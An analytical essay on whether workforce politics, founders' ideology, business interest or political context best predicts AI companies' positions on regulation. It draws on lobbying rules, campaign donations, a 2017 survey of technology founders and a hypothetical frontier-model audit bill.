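# Predicting AI companies' stances on regulation from the politics of the tech sector

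## What would it take to predict an AI company's stance on regulation?

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta spend heavily to shape the laws that will govern them. Eleven large technology companies spent $20 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2026, according to an analysis by the reform group Issue One that Fortune (2026) reported. Legislators, campaigners and investors want to predict which bills a company will fight and which it will accept. Some of them base their predictions on the politics of the companies' founders and employees.

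Recent political spending complicates that reasoning. About 80% of donations from the communications and electronics sector in the 2024 election cycle went to Democrats, with a similar ratio at Google and Microsoft, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Political Wire (2025). Democrats are usually the party friendlier to regulation. Yet The Next Web (2026) reported in July that AI companies and their backers had put hundreds of millions of dollars into the 2026 congressional elections, largely through committees that wanted to stop states from writing their own AI rules and to defeat lawmakers who pushed for tougher ones.

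Counting staff and bosses separately resolves some of the puzzle. Riccardi (2025), in *Even as tech bosses swing to the right*, reported that Santa Clara County, which includes most of Silicon Valley, voted 68% to 28% for Kamala Harris in 2024, while several of the industry's best-known leaders moved towards Donald Trump. Party is also an unreliable guide to views on AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that Republican voters oppose AI regulation more than Democrats do, but that more Republicans want it than oppose it. The Pew Research Center (2025) found Republicans more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI, though it asked in March 2025, two months into a Republican administration, which may account for some of the gap. So knowing that a company's staff are Democrats does not reliably show that they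 want AI regulated, and even if they do, the company may act differently.

### Four predictors and one imaginary bill

Suppose a bill in Congress would require every developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time) to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether the developer follows its own safety plan. Legislators are already close to this. In 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which includes an audit requirement. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that a federal draft soon built on the idea. That draft became the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July and have since revised.

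Outside auditors have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own reviewers, but reliable tests of AI systems are hard to build, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains. A company can therefore give a respectable technical reason for either backing or fighting the imaginary bill, so its stated reasons are weak evidence of why it took its position.

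A forecaster who goes by the political views of a company's employees would look at donations, party registration, surveys and open letters. They would find a large Democratic majority at nearly every company and expect nearly all of them to support the bill.

Leaders' ideology means the views of the founders, executives, directors and major investors who control a company. Forecasts based on it differ from one company to the next. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, helps fund Leading the Future, the largest of the committees working against state AI rules. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave $1 million to a committee on the other side, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). On that evidence, OpenAI should oppose the audit bill and Anthropic should back it. OpenAI is an especially useful case because workforce ideology and leaders' ideology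 yield opposite forecasts for it. Some of its staff gave to committees and candidates that Brockman's side was trying to beat, Mission Local reported. Leaders' views on regulation can be hard to infer, though, because a founder can favour higher taxes on the rich and still distrust regulators.

A forecast based on business interest, meaning what a rule would do to a company's costs, liability, revenue and position against rivals, depends on the rule's details. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its yearly audit applies to developers of such models that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer also faces assessment by a licensed verification body.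 A fixed audit fee is minor for a very large company but a real burden for a start-up that has just crossed the audit thresholds, so the large company might be content for both to pay it. A company that already hires outsiders to test its models would lose little. One that releases open weights (a model's trained parameters, which anyone can then download and run) might lose more, since the Act lists the release of weights among the changes that can call for a fresh risk assessment.

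The last predictor is the political setting: public opinion, incidents, elections, and which other bills are under consideration. A company can hope to avoid audits entirely while no state requires them, but once several states are about to require them in different ways, a single federal requirement becomes more attractive. This suggests that companies will soften their positions together when political pressure rises. That pressure was high by 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists frontier AI measures in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, and the Miami Herald reported that nearly two-thirds of respondents to an Annenberg survey, a bipartisan majority, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

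### How companies act on policy

A company with its own lobbyists must register with Congress once it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, and must then report every quarter. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) lists what each report must include: the issues and bill numbers, the chambers and agencies contacted, the lobbyists' names, and the total spent, to the nearest $10,000. The report doesn't include which side the company took, so a company that reports lobbying on an audit bill may have asked Congress to reject it, weaken it or pass it.

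Different rules apply to election spending. Federal law bars companies from giving their own funds to candidates, but a company may run a political action committee, or company PAC, that collects voluntary donations and gives each candidate at most $5,000 per election. According to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024), the company may ask only its shareholders, its executive and administrative staff, and their families to contribute. A company PAC is therefore a poor guide to the views of the whole workforce. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums, including money from a company's treasury, as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate with them.

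Nonprofit advocacy groups are less transparent. According to Chung's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025), a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation may lobby without limit, may campaign as long as that is not its main activity, and generally does not have to disclose its donors. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that argues for AI safety rules and has ties to three super PACs. According to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, the group does not disclose its donors, but Anthropic announced the gift, and a spokesman said the money may be used only to educate the public about AI policy. It would therefore be a mistake to count the $20 million as election spending by Anthropic.

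A trade association lobbies for many companies at once, and the tax code gives it much the same freedom. Apple, Google and other large technology companies fund one such association, Chamber of Progress. In 2025 it started an effort to repair the industry's relations with Democrats, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Seeks to Bolster Democratic Ties Ahead of 2026 Election* (2025). A member can let its association lobby for it and never take a position in its own name.

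Almost every AI bill raises the question of preemption, which is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Senate defeated an attempt to restrict state AI laws in July 2025, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts. An early draft of the FRONTIER Act drew heavy criticism for including preemption. The July 2026 text kept a narrower form, which would have taken precedence over new state laws on outside audits and incident reporting, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Preemption makes a company's support for a bill harder to interpret, since a company may back a federal audit bill because it wants audits or because it wants to avoid fifty state versions.

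### Coding a stance

A stance, here, is a company's stated or documented position on a particular bill or rule. It takes one of four values, running from hostile to friendly:

1. **Opposed.** The company has said, in a letter, testimony or public statement, that the bill should not pass.
2. **No public position.** Nobody can find such a statement either way.
3. **Conditional.** The company would support the bill, or drop its objections, if legislators changed it, or it endorses some parts and withholds support from the rest.
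4. **Supported.** The company has endorsed the bill as it stands.

The steps are in order but not evenly spaced, so averaging them would mean little. Each stance applies to one version of a bill on one date, because both companies and bills change. In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, backed the outside-audit proposal in the FRONTIER Act, the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind. The CBS News headline, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, suggests step 4, but according to the article OpenAI supports "parts of" the bill, which is step 3.

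Step 2 needs the most care. Days after the FRONTIER Act's introduction, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* collected praise from research institutes and advocacy groups, but none from AI developers. A company that is silent in public may be lobbying hard in private, so its silence is not evidence of opposition or even indifference.

A company with no public position may also be leaving the work to its trade association, so the association's position goes in a separate column. Suppose five rivals belong to an association that opposes the audit bill, but two of them have publicly endorsed it. Copying the association's position to every member would contradict the record for those two and erase the differences that a forecaster wants to explain. Outsiders also cannot tell which members pushed for the association's position. Under the lobbying rules, a member that only pays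 dues counts as passive, and the association need not name it in its filings. Two columns let a forecaster see when a company has no public position but its association opposes the bill, which suggests that the company may be relying on the association to oppose it.

In other industries too, a company's public statements can be a poor guide to its paid influence. In *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S*, Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyze 52,000 news articles and press releases about 836 large companies, and found 9,917 public stances on partisan issues such as climate change and abortion. How often a company took such stances was only weakly related to how much it lobbied or gave to campaigns. The relationship may be stronger for AI regulation, because an audit rule directly affects an AI developer's core business, while most of the issues in the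 study had little to do with the companies' core business. It is still safer to record public statements and paid influence separately.

### When a predictor is worth having

A predictor is useful if it does better than a forecast made with no knowledge of the company. The simplest such forecast is that a company will oppose any binding rule, and the base rate is the share of cases in which that forecast is right. Here are five invented companies facing the audit bill.

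| Company | Staff donations going to Democrats | Leaders fund campaigns against AI rules | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | Yes | Opposed |
| B | 85% | Yes | Opposed |
| C | 85% | No | Opposed |
| D | 85% | No | Conditional |
| E | 85% | No | Supported |

If forecasts are scored only on whether each company opposes the bill, guessing "opposed" every time gets three of the five right. A forecaster who assumes that companies with Democratic staff won't oppose the bill gets only D and E right. No rule based on the staff column can get more than three right, because the figure is the same in every row and the rule must give the same answer for every company. The leaders column does vary, and the rule "opposed if the leaders fund such campaigns, otherwise not" gets four right, missing only C.

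Four against three is a thin margin, and real data is not much more plentiful. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and only a handful of major bills have tested their stances, so a worthless predictor could beat the base rate by luck. The base rate can also change. If most companies come to accept audits, "opposed" will no longer be the guess a predictor has to beat.

Workforces differ, and a finer measure of their politics may distinguish companies with similar party shares. Anthropic's employees had made 302 political donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026, apparently favouring candidates who want stricter AI rules, while OpenAI's employees gave on a smaller scale, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. A measure that captures such differences might explain why the two companies disagree.

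Employee donations can help predict a company's stance only if they come before it. People choose employers partly for what the company stands for, and some leave when it disappoints them, so donations from 2026 may result from a position the company took in 2024. Business interest is a worse problem because it can plausibly explain either stance after the fact. An analyst can attribute a company's opposition to audits to their cost, or its support to the burden they place on smaller rivals. A forecast should therefore count only if it was written down before the company stated its position, when it could still have been wrong.

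Much of the confusion about tech politics comes from failing to separate what the industry as a whole will do from how one company will differ from another. Traits that all the companies share can matter a great deal to what the industry does. A common dislike of liability could explain why AI developers resist a bill that hospitals would welcome, and a turn in public opinion could explain why they all soften their positions in the same year. Neither would explain why Anthropic and OpenAI ended up linked to rival campaign networks. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that one independent researcher traces that split to competition between the two companies and their differing approaches to safety.

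Following one company over time helps somewhat with both questions, because much about the company stays the same while its staff, leaders or surroundings change. Conway and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the large companies they studied. Across companies, having more Democratic employees, executives or directors was associated with more liberal stances. Within the same company over time, most of these links weakened, but the link with the directors' party persisted.

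## What do technology founders think about regulation?

Much of the evidence on technology founders' political views comes from a February 2017 survey. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, reported that most technology founders voted for Democrats and wanted higher taxes on the rich, but disliked regulation almost as much as Republican donors did.

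If that mix still holds and extends to AI, forecasters should expect AI companies to resist new rules whichever party their founders vote for. The survey is weaker evidence for this conclusion than its headline numbers suggest.

### Democrats who don't want tight regulation

Broockman and colleagues took a random sample of 8,499 people listed in 2013 as founders or chief executives on Crunchbase, a database of people in the technology industry. They used some of them for small pilot surveys, then wrote to a fresh group of 4,245. Of these, 691 answered, a response rate of 16%. The researchers excluded 88 who were neither US citizens nor US residents, leaving 603. The typical respondent was a millionaire who had founded a company with about 100 employees and still ran it. Together, the respondents' companies had raised more than $19.6 billion from investors.

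For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to 1,152 political donors, each of whom had given to only one party, and to 1,636 members of the public. Nearly everyone answered in the same week, so a news event between surveys can't explain the differences. The researchers also filed their main predictions in advance, which makes it less likely that they looked for a pattern afterwards.

Founders clearly leaned Democratic. In the 2016 election, 75.2% supported Hillary Clinton and 8.8% Donald Trump. Large majorities favoured higher taxes on incomes above $1 million (83%) and universal health care even if it meant raising taxes (82%). In another question, founders chose among four combinations of views on regulating business and on taxing the wealthy to pay for social programmes.

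| Group | Regulate tightly, tax the wealthy | Don't regulate tightly, tax the wealthy | Regulate tightly, don't tax the wealthy | Don't regulate tightly, don't tax the wealthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 17.9% | 60.1% | 2.8% | 19.3% |
| Democratic donors | 62.6% | 34.7% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Republican donors | 2.8% | 20.9% | 1.6% | 74.7% |
| Democrats in the public | 53.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
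| Republicans in the public | 28.8% | 34.5% | 9.3% | 27.4% |
| Millionaires in the public | 31.8% | 30.3% | 9.1% | 28.8% |

Founders were the only group here in which a majority chose to tax the wealthy but not regulate tightly. In total, 79% of founders rejected tight regulation (the sum of two columns), compared with 62% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats in the public.

The founders typically thought that government should let markets work without much regulation and then redistribute generously, as two of the researchers wrote in Good Authority's *America’s tech entrepreneurs are Democrats not libertarians* (2017). It would be wrong to call them libertarians, since only 23.5% agreed that they would like a government that does nothing except provide defence and police, compared with 43.8% of ordinary Democrats.

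The researchers also combined seven questions into an index of opposition to regulation that runs from 0 to 1. Founders averaged 0.60, close to Republican donors at 0.65 and far above Democrats in the public at 0.36. But these averages depend on which questions were included. The gaps were huge on three of them, two about labour law and one about whether Uber should follow the same rules as taxis. For example, 82% of founders said that it is too hard to fire workers and that government should get out of the way, compared with about 30% of Democrats in the public.

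Founders and ordinary Democrats gave nearly the same answer to the most general question in the index, which asked whether government regulation of business does more harm than good. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), founders averaged 2.61 and Democrats in the public averaged 2.58, a difference well within the margin of error. Democratic donors disagreed much more, averaging 1.67. The claim that founders are much more hostile to regulation than other Democrats is therefore strongest for hiring, firing and ride-hailing. On the general question, it holds for the comparison with donors but not with ordinary Democrats.

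### Principle or self-interest?

Broockman and colleagues attribute the pattern to predispositions, lasting values or attitudes, such as trust in markets, that shape a person's views on many policies. They theorize that an industry attracts people with particular predispositions, that some of these people do better in it than others, and that working there changes them further. Technology founders trust markets and admire entrepreneurs, so they dislike regulation. Other predispositions push them in the opposite direction on other issues. For example, they are unusually cosmopolitan, which fits their support for trade and immigration.

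Founders may oppose regulation on principle, or they may oppose rules that would cost them money. A forecaster needs to know which explanation is right. If founders object on principle, they should also oppose rules for other industries and hesitate to back a rule that would help their own company. If they are protecting their profits, their views will change with the details of each rule, and business interest will be the better predictor.

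In the best-known test, half of each group read a question about Uber raising fares on a holiday, when demand is high, and the other half read the same question about florists raising the price of flowers. Among founders, 93% called Uber's increase fair and 96% called the florists' fair. Founders gain nothing from expensive flowers, so they should have been more forgiving of Uber if they were only defending their own industry. Most ordinary Democrats and Republicans thought the florists were being unfair.

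The experiment is good evidence that founders see markets differently from most people, but weaker evidence about their views on regulation. Someone can think a price unfair without wanting a law against it, or think it fair and still want the seller inspected. Founders also set prices themselves, so they may sympathise with sellers in any industry. The experiment therefore rules out loyalty to the technology industry much better than loyalty to business owners as an explanation for their views.

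A second experiment changed the wording of the "more harm than good" statement, so that some respondents read about regulation of the technology, financial or pharmaceutical industry instead of business in general. Naming technology raised founders' agreement by 0.28 points. It also raised agreement by 0.46 points among Democratic donors and 0.19 among Democrats in the public, most of whom had no technology company to protect, so the founders' increase is not clear evidence of self-interest. The researchers concluded that many Americans think regulation does more harm in technology than elsewhere.

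The other half of this experiment fits their theory less well. When the statement was about the financial industry, founders' agreement fell by half a point to 2.11, below the midpoint of the scale, while agreement among Democrats in the public fell only to 2.38. Founders were therefore more accepting of financial regulation than ordinary Democrats were, which is odd for people who dislike regulation on principle. They seem to have judged industries separately, much as Democratic donors did.

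The pre-analysis plan in the online appendix to *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* describes a question about tax breaks that would name a technology company for some respondents and a different kind of company for others. The researchers expected founders to be more supportive of tax breaks for technology companies than for other companies, and wrote that this would show that self-interest explains some of their views. Neither the paper nor the appendix includes the result. Broockman later told an interviewer that at least some of founders' views surely have to do with self-interest, according to Gelfand (2020), in *The Rise of the ‘Liberaltarian’*.

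Financial self-interest is a weaker explanation for the views of students, who don't yet have companies or stock options. In March 2018 the researchers surveyed undergraduates at Stanford, which produces more technology founders than any other US university. They got replies from 158 computer science majors and 76 biology majors, about half of those they contacted in each subject. On the four-way question, 57% of the computer science majors chose to tax the wealthy but not regulate tightly, nearly the same share as among founders, compared with 39% of the biology majors. The computer science majors also matched founders on the fairness of price rises.

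About three-quarters of founders wanted private-sector unions to have less influence, but only about a quarter of computer science students did, which made the students similar to other Democrats. Trust in markets seems to come early and hostility to unions later, perhaps from the experience of employing people, which would make that hostility partly a matter of self-interest. But a generational difference could produce the same gap, and two small samples from one university can't settle the question. Most computer science graduates will become employees rather than founders, so a liberal technology workforce may share some of the founders' scepticism about regulation.

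Where founders live and how rich they are do not seem to explain their views. The gap between founders and ordinary Democrats stayed about the same when the researchers compared people in the same zip code, and it shrank only slightly, from 0.24 to 0.20 on the index, when they adjusted for education, gender, age and income. Millionaires outside the industry were more supportive of regulation than founders, although the survey included only about 70 of them.

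Founders' support for higher taxes is also evidence that their politics are not purely selfish. Ferenstein, a journalist and one of the survey's three researchers, argued this in Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley’s long-term politics*. He had interviewed dozens of founders before the survey and found a coherent philosophy behind their answers, which was that technology makes everyone richer, so government should support it and share out the gains. In the survey, 80% put economic growth ahead of equality. But the tax questions were about income, and a founder's wealth is usually in shares. President Biden's later proposal to tax unrealised capital gains, the rise in value of assets not yet sold, would have hurt start-ups much more, according to Noahpinion's *Understanding the new Tech Right*, an essay from the 2024 campaign. Founders might have been less supportive if the researchers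 had asked about a tax of that kind.

Predispositions probably matter, but they are poor predictors of an individual's views. In the public sample, the researchers tested three attitudes as predictors of opposition to regulation: a preference for private delivery of services, doubts about government programmes, and admiration for entrepreneurs. Each alone accounted for 2% to 4% of the variation. Single survey questions are noisy, so the true links may be stronger, but admiration for entrepreneurs alone is still a very weak predictor of how a founder will judge a particular bill.

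### Founders wanted more rules for some products

Summaries of the survey tend to omit the questions most relevant to AI, in which respondents said whether government regulation should increase, stay the same or decrease in a list of areas. The researchers analyzed answers about three technology areas (drones, self-driving cars and how internet companies handle people's data) and three others (finance, health insurance, and oil and gas). They scored opposition to regulation as 0 for "increase", 0.5 for "stay the same" and 1 for "decrease".

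They then fitted a regression, which here amounts to comparing four averages. It starts from the average Democrat, counting both donors and members of the public, who scored 0.200 on the non-technology areas. Being a founder adds 0.083. Asking about a technology area adds 0.053. A final term, 0.012, allows for founders reacting to technology differently from other Democrats, and it was too small to distinguish from zero. For founders judging technology, the four numbers add up:

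0.200 + 0.083 + 0.053 + 0.012 = 0.348

The other averages come from leaving out the terms that don't apply.

| Average opposition to regulation | Democrats (donors and public) | Technology founders |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, health insurance, oil and gas | 0.200 | 0.283 |
| Drones, self-driving cars, internet data | 0.253 | 0.348 |

Founders opposed regulation more than Democrats did, by roughly the same amount whether or not the regulation targeted the technology industry. Broockman and colleagues count this as further evidence that founders oppose regulation on principle rather than out of self-interest.

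On average, technology founders wanted more regulation of drones, driverless cars and data, though they were less keen on it than Democrats were. Founders scored 0.348 on a scale where 0.5 would mean that equal numbers wanted more regulation and less. Doubling the distance below 0.5 gives the margin by which "increase" beat "decrease", which was about 30 percentage points for founders judging technology products and about 49 for Democrats.

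This is in some tension with the 79% who rejected tight regulation, but "tightly" is a strong word, and a founder can dislike tight regulation of business in general while thinking that drones need some rules. Drones and self-driving cars were also new and lightly regulated in 2017, so a founder who asked for more regulation may have wanted only a modest amount.

Another survey of entrepreneurs, from the Foundation for American Innovation, had similar results. Respondents thought some kinds of regulation help innovation, including rules that let informed users consent to risky technologies, and others hinder it. The survey report relies on a founder poll from late 2015 for background, so it should not count as new evidence of founders' opinions.

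### From drones to AI models

The four-way question suggests that about four in five founders would oppose the hypothetical bill requiring yearly outside audits of frontier AI developers, while the product questions suggest that founders would lean in favour. The product questions are more similar to the bill because they concern particular new technologies that can hurt people outside the company, but the match is still not very close.

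Most founders do not make drones or self-driving cars. A founder of a payroll software company who wants stricter drone rules is asking other companies to bear the cost. This also weakens the survey's test of self-interest, because "technology" covers many largely unrelated businesses. A bill requiring audits of AI companies would apply to their main product, and the survey has almost no evidence on how founders respond to rules of that kind. The closest questions are about hiring and firing, which affect every employer, and on those founders overwhelmingly opposed regulation.

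The survey also did not cover catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. It isn't obvious how trust in markets would affect a founder's views on these risks. A founder can believe that customers will abandon a bad taxi service and also believe that a dangerous enough AI system would kill everyone before the market could respond.

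The sample consisted of people who already had companies in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. It under-represented the most successful founders. In the Crunchbase sample, 16% of companies had been sold or had listed on the stock market, but only 5.4% of the respondents' companies had. Founders of companies that had shut down were also missing, which biases the sample in the opposite direction. Most respondents ran private start-ups, and they have more to fear from a fixed compliance cost than the head of a very large AI company does.

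The average founder's views don't help much in telling companies apart. Greg Brockman and Dario Amodei fund opposite sides of the fight over AI rules, so a survey that gives one forecast for all founders has to be wrong about one of them. The survey is most useful for predicting how the industry as a whole will behave, because it gives a reason to expect some resistance to regulation even from companies whose leaders vote for Democrats. Broockman and colleagues wrote that they could not firmly establish cause and effect, and they left it to later research to study what business leaders do when their predispositions conflict with their industry's interests.

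### A forecast that assumed founders would stay Democrats

The researchers expected founders to pull the Democratic Party away from regulation, especially of labour and product markets, while strengthening its support for redistribution. They expected this because founders were rich and getting richer and gave mostly to Democrats, and because a majority of the Democratic donors in the survey thought founders would gain influence in the party. Parties also often change when a powerful group inside them agrees with most of the platform and pushes against the rest. In the Gelfand interview in 2020, Malhotra was still confident that founders would "double down" on traditional Democratic causes and move the party to the right on regulation. The earlier Good Authority article was more cautious and said it was hard to predict how the conflict within the party would turn out.

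In *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (2023), Malhotra expressed doubts about the forecast. He drew on the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that a group unhappy with its party can argue from inside (voice) or leave (exit). The forecast had assumed that founders would choose voice. That had worked well for the industry under President Obama, when regulation was fairly lax. Under Biden, the Justice Department sued Google over its market power and the Federal Trade Commission became more eager to regulate technology companies. Malhotra suspected that founders were also becoming more conservative on other matters, such as Covid restrictions, racial equity and free speech, but he acknowledged that this was conjecture and that he had no survey evidence for it.

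The researchers correctly predicted that founders and Democrats would fight over regulation, but they did not foresee that some of the most powerful founders would leave the party. This error is useful to anyone forecasting AI policy because the researchers had good data on what founders believed. They still misjudged what some founders would do, largely because the Democratic Party changed.

### How many moved to the right?

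According to RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025), the writer Richard Hanania seems to have coined the phrase "tech right" in 2023 to describe the rightward turn of figures such as Elon Musk, the investor David Sacks and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. All three supported Trump in 2024, as did Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz. The chief executives of Google and Meta attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and it looked to many people as if the industry had changed sides.

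Few prominent technology figures had declared for Trump by the summer of 2024, and Noahpinion mocked how short the list was. Some, such as the investor Peter Thiel and Palmer Luckey, who created the Oculus headset, were already on the right in 2016. Fortune (2024) called reports of a Republican stronghold exaggerated, and The New York Review of Books judged that Trumpism was still a minority tendency among the industry's elite, though right-wing ideas had found a wider audience there during Biden's presidency. A former mayor of Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters, told Riccardi in 2025 that the shift came down to "a handful of people who've gotten the attention". Santa Clara County swung 8 points towards Trump in 2024, but so did California as a whole, so the swing isn't evidence of a shift specific to technology.

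Investors were split, sometimes within one firm. ABC News' *Which candidate is better for tech innovation* reported that John O'Farrell, a general partner at Andreessen and Horowitz's own firm, backed Kamala Harris. More than 700 venture capitalists signed up to a group called VCs for Kamala, according to The Washington Times (2024). When the group polled its members, 89% strongly agreed that a "handful of billionaires" could not accurately represent the industry's views, and another 9% agreed, Quartz reported. The poll is a nearly worthless measure of investors in general, because every respondent had already signed up to support Harris, but it does show that not all investors followed their colleagues to the right. Even some of these supporters complained about Democrats' approach to business, according to The Star's *Silicon Valley backers want Harris to prioritize abortion rights, pro-tech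 policies* (2024), so backing Harris did not imply enthusiasm for regulation.

*Where Silicon Valley is spending its millions in political donations, charted* (Brice and Rapp, 2024) adds up individual donations by well-known technology figures from 2020 to September 2024. The two largest donors were Democrats, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who had each given more than $55 million. Thiel, Andreessen and Horowitz came next. The count probably understates the money on the right, because it stops more than six weeks before the election and leaves out gifts through companies and through nonprofits that hide their donors. The shift towards Republicans was clearer among the very richest. A Washington Post study of the 100 richest Americans, summarised by FlowingData (2025), found that many of technology's wealthiest people had moved towards the party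 in 2024.

The small number of converts may matter less than their influence over AI companies. Musk founded the AI company xAI, Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Andreessen and Horowitz invest in start-ups across the AI industry. Ten people in such positions are a tiny fraction of founders, but they can decide what several large AI companies ask of government. A new survey of 600 ordinary founders could therefore find no change since 2017 and still be a bad guide to how those companies will lobby.

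It is also hard to tell which founders changed their minds. Zuckerberg began praising Trump after Trump had threatened to imprison him, according to Riccardi, and later gave $1 million to the inauguration fund. He may have come to agree with Trump, or he may have been protecting himself. By mid-2024 Trump was the favourite to win, and Noahpinion pointed out that business leaders had a reason to align themselves with him whatever they believed. The essay's list of forces pushing the industry to the right also mixes self-interest and conviction. It includes taxes, regulation, antitrust cases and cryptocurrency policy, but also resentment of hostile press coverage and of left-wing activism at work. New rules for AI were one of the grievances, and Semafor's *How Trump won, and Biden lost, part of Silicon Valley* (2024) noted that the shift mattered for AI regulation in particular.

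Founders' views may have changed least on regulation. In 2017 most founders had just backed Clinton, and most already opposed tight regulation of business. Over the next seven years Democrats became more willing to regulate technology companies, and Republicans promised to limit AI regulation. A founder could therefore have voted for Clinton in 2016 and Trump in 2024 without changing their mind about regulation. A forecaster who measured leaders' ideology by party would record a large change, and might wrongly expect the founder's company to change its stance on AI bills.

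## What do employees of AI companies believe, and how is it measured?

Forecasters can measure workforce ideology, the political views of a company's employees, through donations, voter registration or surveys. Donations and voter registration mostly show which party employees prefer. Surveys could show what they think of AI rules, such as whether OpenAI's engineers would welcome yearly outside audits, but the staff surveys Anthropic has published covered other topics.

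### Donations, voter files and surveys

Federal campaigns report the name, employer and occupation of each person whose donations total more than $200, and the Federal Election Commission publishes the reports. Journalists can add up the donations by employer, but the listed employer is sometimes wrong. For example, Transformer found $17,500 in donations listed under OpenAI from someone who had left for Anthropic in 2024.

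A more serious problem is that very few employees donate. The $880,000 that Anthropic's employees had given by the end of March 2026 came from only about 70 people, who gave just over $12,500 each on average. That August, 1,334 people answered a company staff poll, according to a summary of the results by PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum. The number of donors was about 5% of the number of respondents, which excludes staff who ignored the poll. Half of the donors gave $6,500 or less, while the three largest gave nearly a third of the total. People who can spare that much and are willing to be named alongside their employer are not typical of any workforce. Employees who disagree with their boss also have a reason to keep their donations under $200.

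Federal records also miss gifts to state politicians, which matters because much of the fight over AI safety bills has taken place in the states. Beale (2026), in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, found such gifts in Massachusetts while lawmakers there were considering AI safety rules.

Voter registration records cover far more people than donation records do. Reuben Hurst, Justin Frake and Max Kagan linked voter files to online worker profiles, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026), where Hurst teaches. Their dataset, *VRscores*, covers 24.5 million workers at more than 534,000 employers between 2012 and 2024. It matches the American workforce better than donation records do on party, seniority, occupation and industry.

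The researchers also checked how well the two kinds of measure agree. The correlation was 0.51, so either measure accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. For one organisation in five, the measures disagreed about whether it leaned Democratic or Republican, which makes it risky to rely on donations alone. Large technology companies lean so far towards the Democrats that the two measures would probably agree on the direction, but they could easily disagree about which company leans furthest.

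Voter files also have gaps. Conway and colleagues, who matched employees of large companies to voter records in a similar way, had recorded party registration for only 33 states. The data supplier estimates party for the other 17, and the researchers discarded those estimates. The 17 include Washington, where Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters, and Texas, where Tesla has its headquarters. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, does record party, though voters there can register without choosing one. Non-citizens cannot register, and AI companies recruit many researchers from abroad. The *VRscores* data also end in 2024, before OpenAI and Anthropic did much of their hiring.

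With a survey, researchers can reach people who neither vote nor donate, and ask them about a particular bill. But outsiders struggle to get a list of a company's staff, and a company that surveys its own people chooses the questions and decides what to publish. The 2018 survey of Stanford students is the best older evidence on future technology workers, but it did not cover AI, and it is hard to know how many of those students now work for an AI company.

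### Nearly every technology company leans Democratic

The sector's donations also leaned heavily Democratic before 2024, when the ratio was roughly four to one. In *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right*, Pardes and Burke found that 15% of donations from employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta went to Republicans during a midterm campaign, probably that of 2022. That share was higher than in the two previous elections.

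In September 2024 Reuters reported that even at Elon Musk's companies Tesla, SpaceX and X, employees had given more to Kamala Harris's campaign than to Donald Trump's. Musk was spending heavily to elect Trump at the time, so a forecaster who inferred his politics from his employees' donations would have picked the wrong party.

Party lean therefore does little to distinguish real technology companies, as with the five invented ones. The differences are perhaps a few percentage points, small enough that using a different measure or election year could reverse them.

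### Gifts to candidates who want AI rules

Some donations are better evidence of employees' views on AI than the recipient's party is. Scott Wiener of California and Alex Bores of New York, Democrats who ran for Congress in 2026, had each sponsored a well-known state AI safety bill. In Transformer's count to the end of March, they were the two largest recipients of donations from Anthropic employees. Bores had received $186,000 and Wiener more than $110,000, together about a third of what the company's employees had given. OpenAI employees had given more than $300,000 in 162 donations, about half the number made by Anthropic employees. Many of the largest OpenAI donors seemed to work on AI safety.

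A donation to Bores is better evidence that an employee cares about AI than a donation to Wiener. Wiener has represented San Francisco in the state senate for years and is well known there for his housing bills, so an engineer who lives in the city could support him without caring about AI. Bores was running against other Democrats in a primary on the other side of the country, so party loyalty doesn't explain why someone in San Francisco would send him money. But some donors may have given only because they disliked the AI industry's spending against him.

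Mission Local later went through federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 and counted donors as well as dollars.

| Employer | Gave to Bores's campaign | Gave to Wiener's campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 45 people, $254,000 | 34 people, $200,000 |
| OpenAI | 16 people, $86,000 | 17 people, $93,000 |
| Google DeepMind | No figure given | 4 people, about $19,000 |

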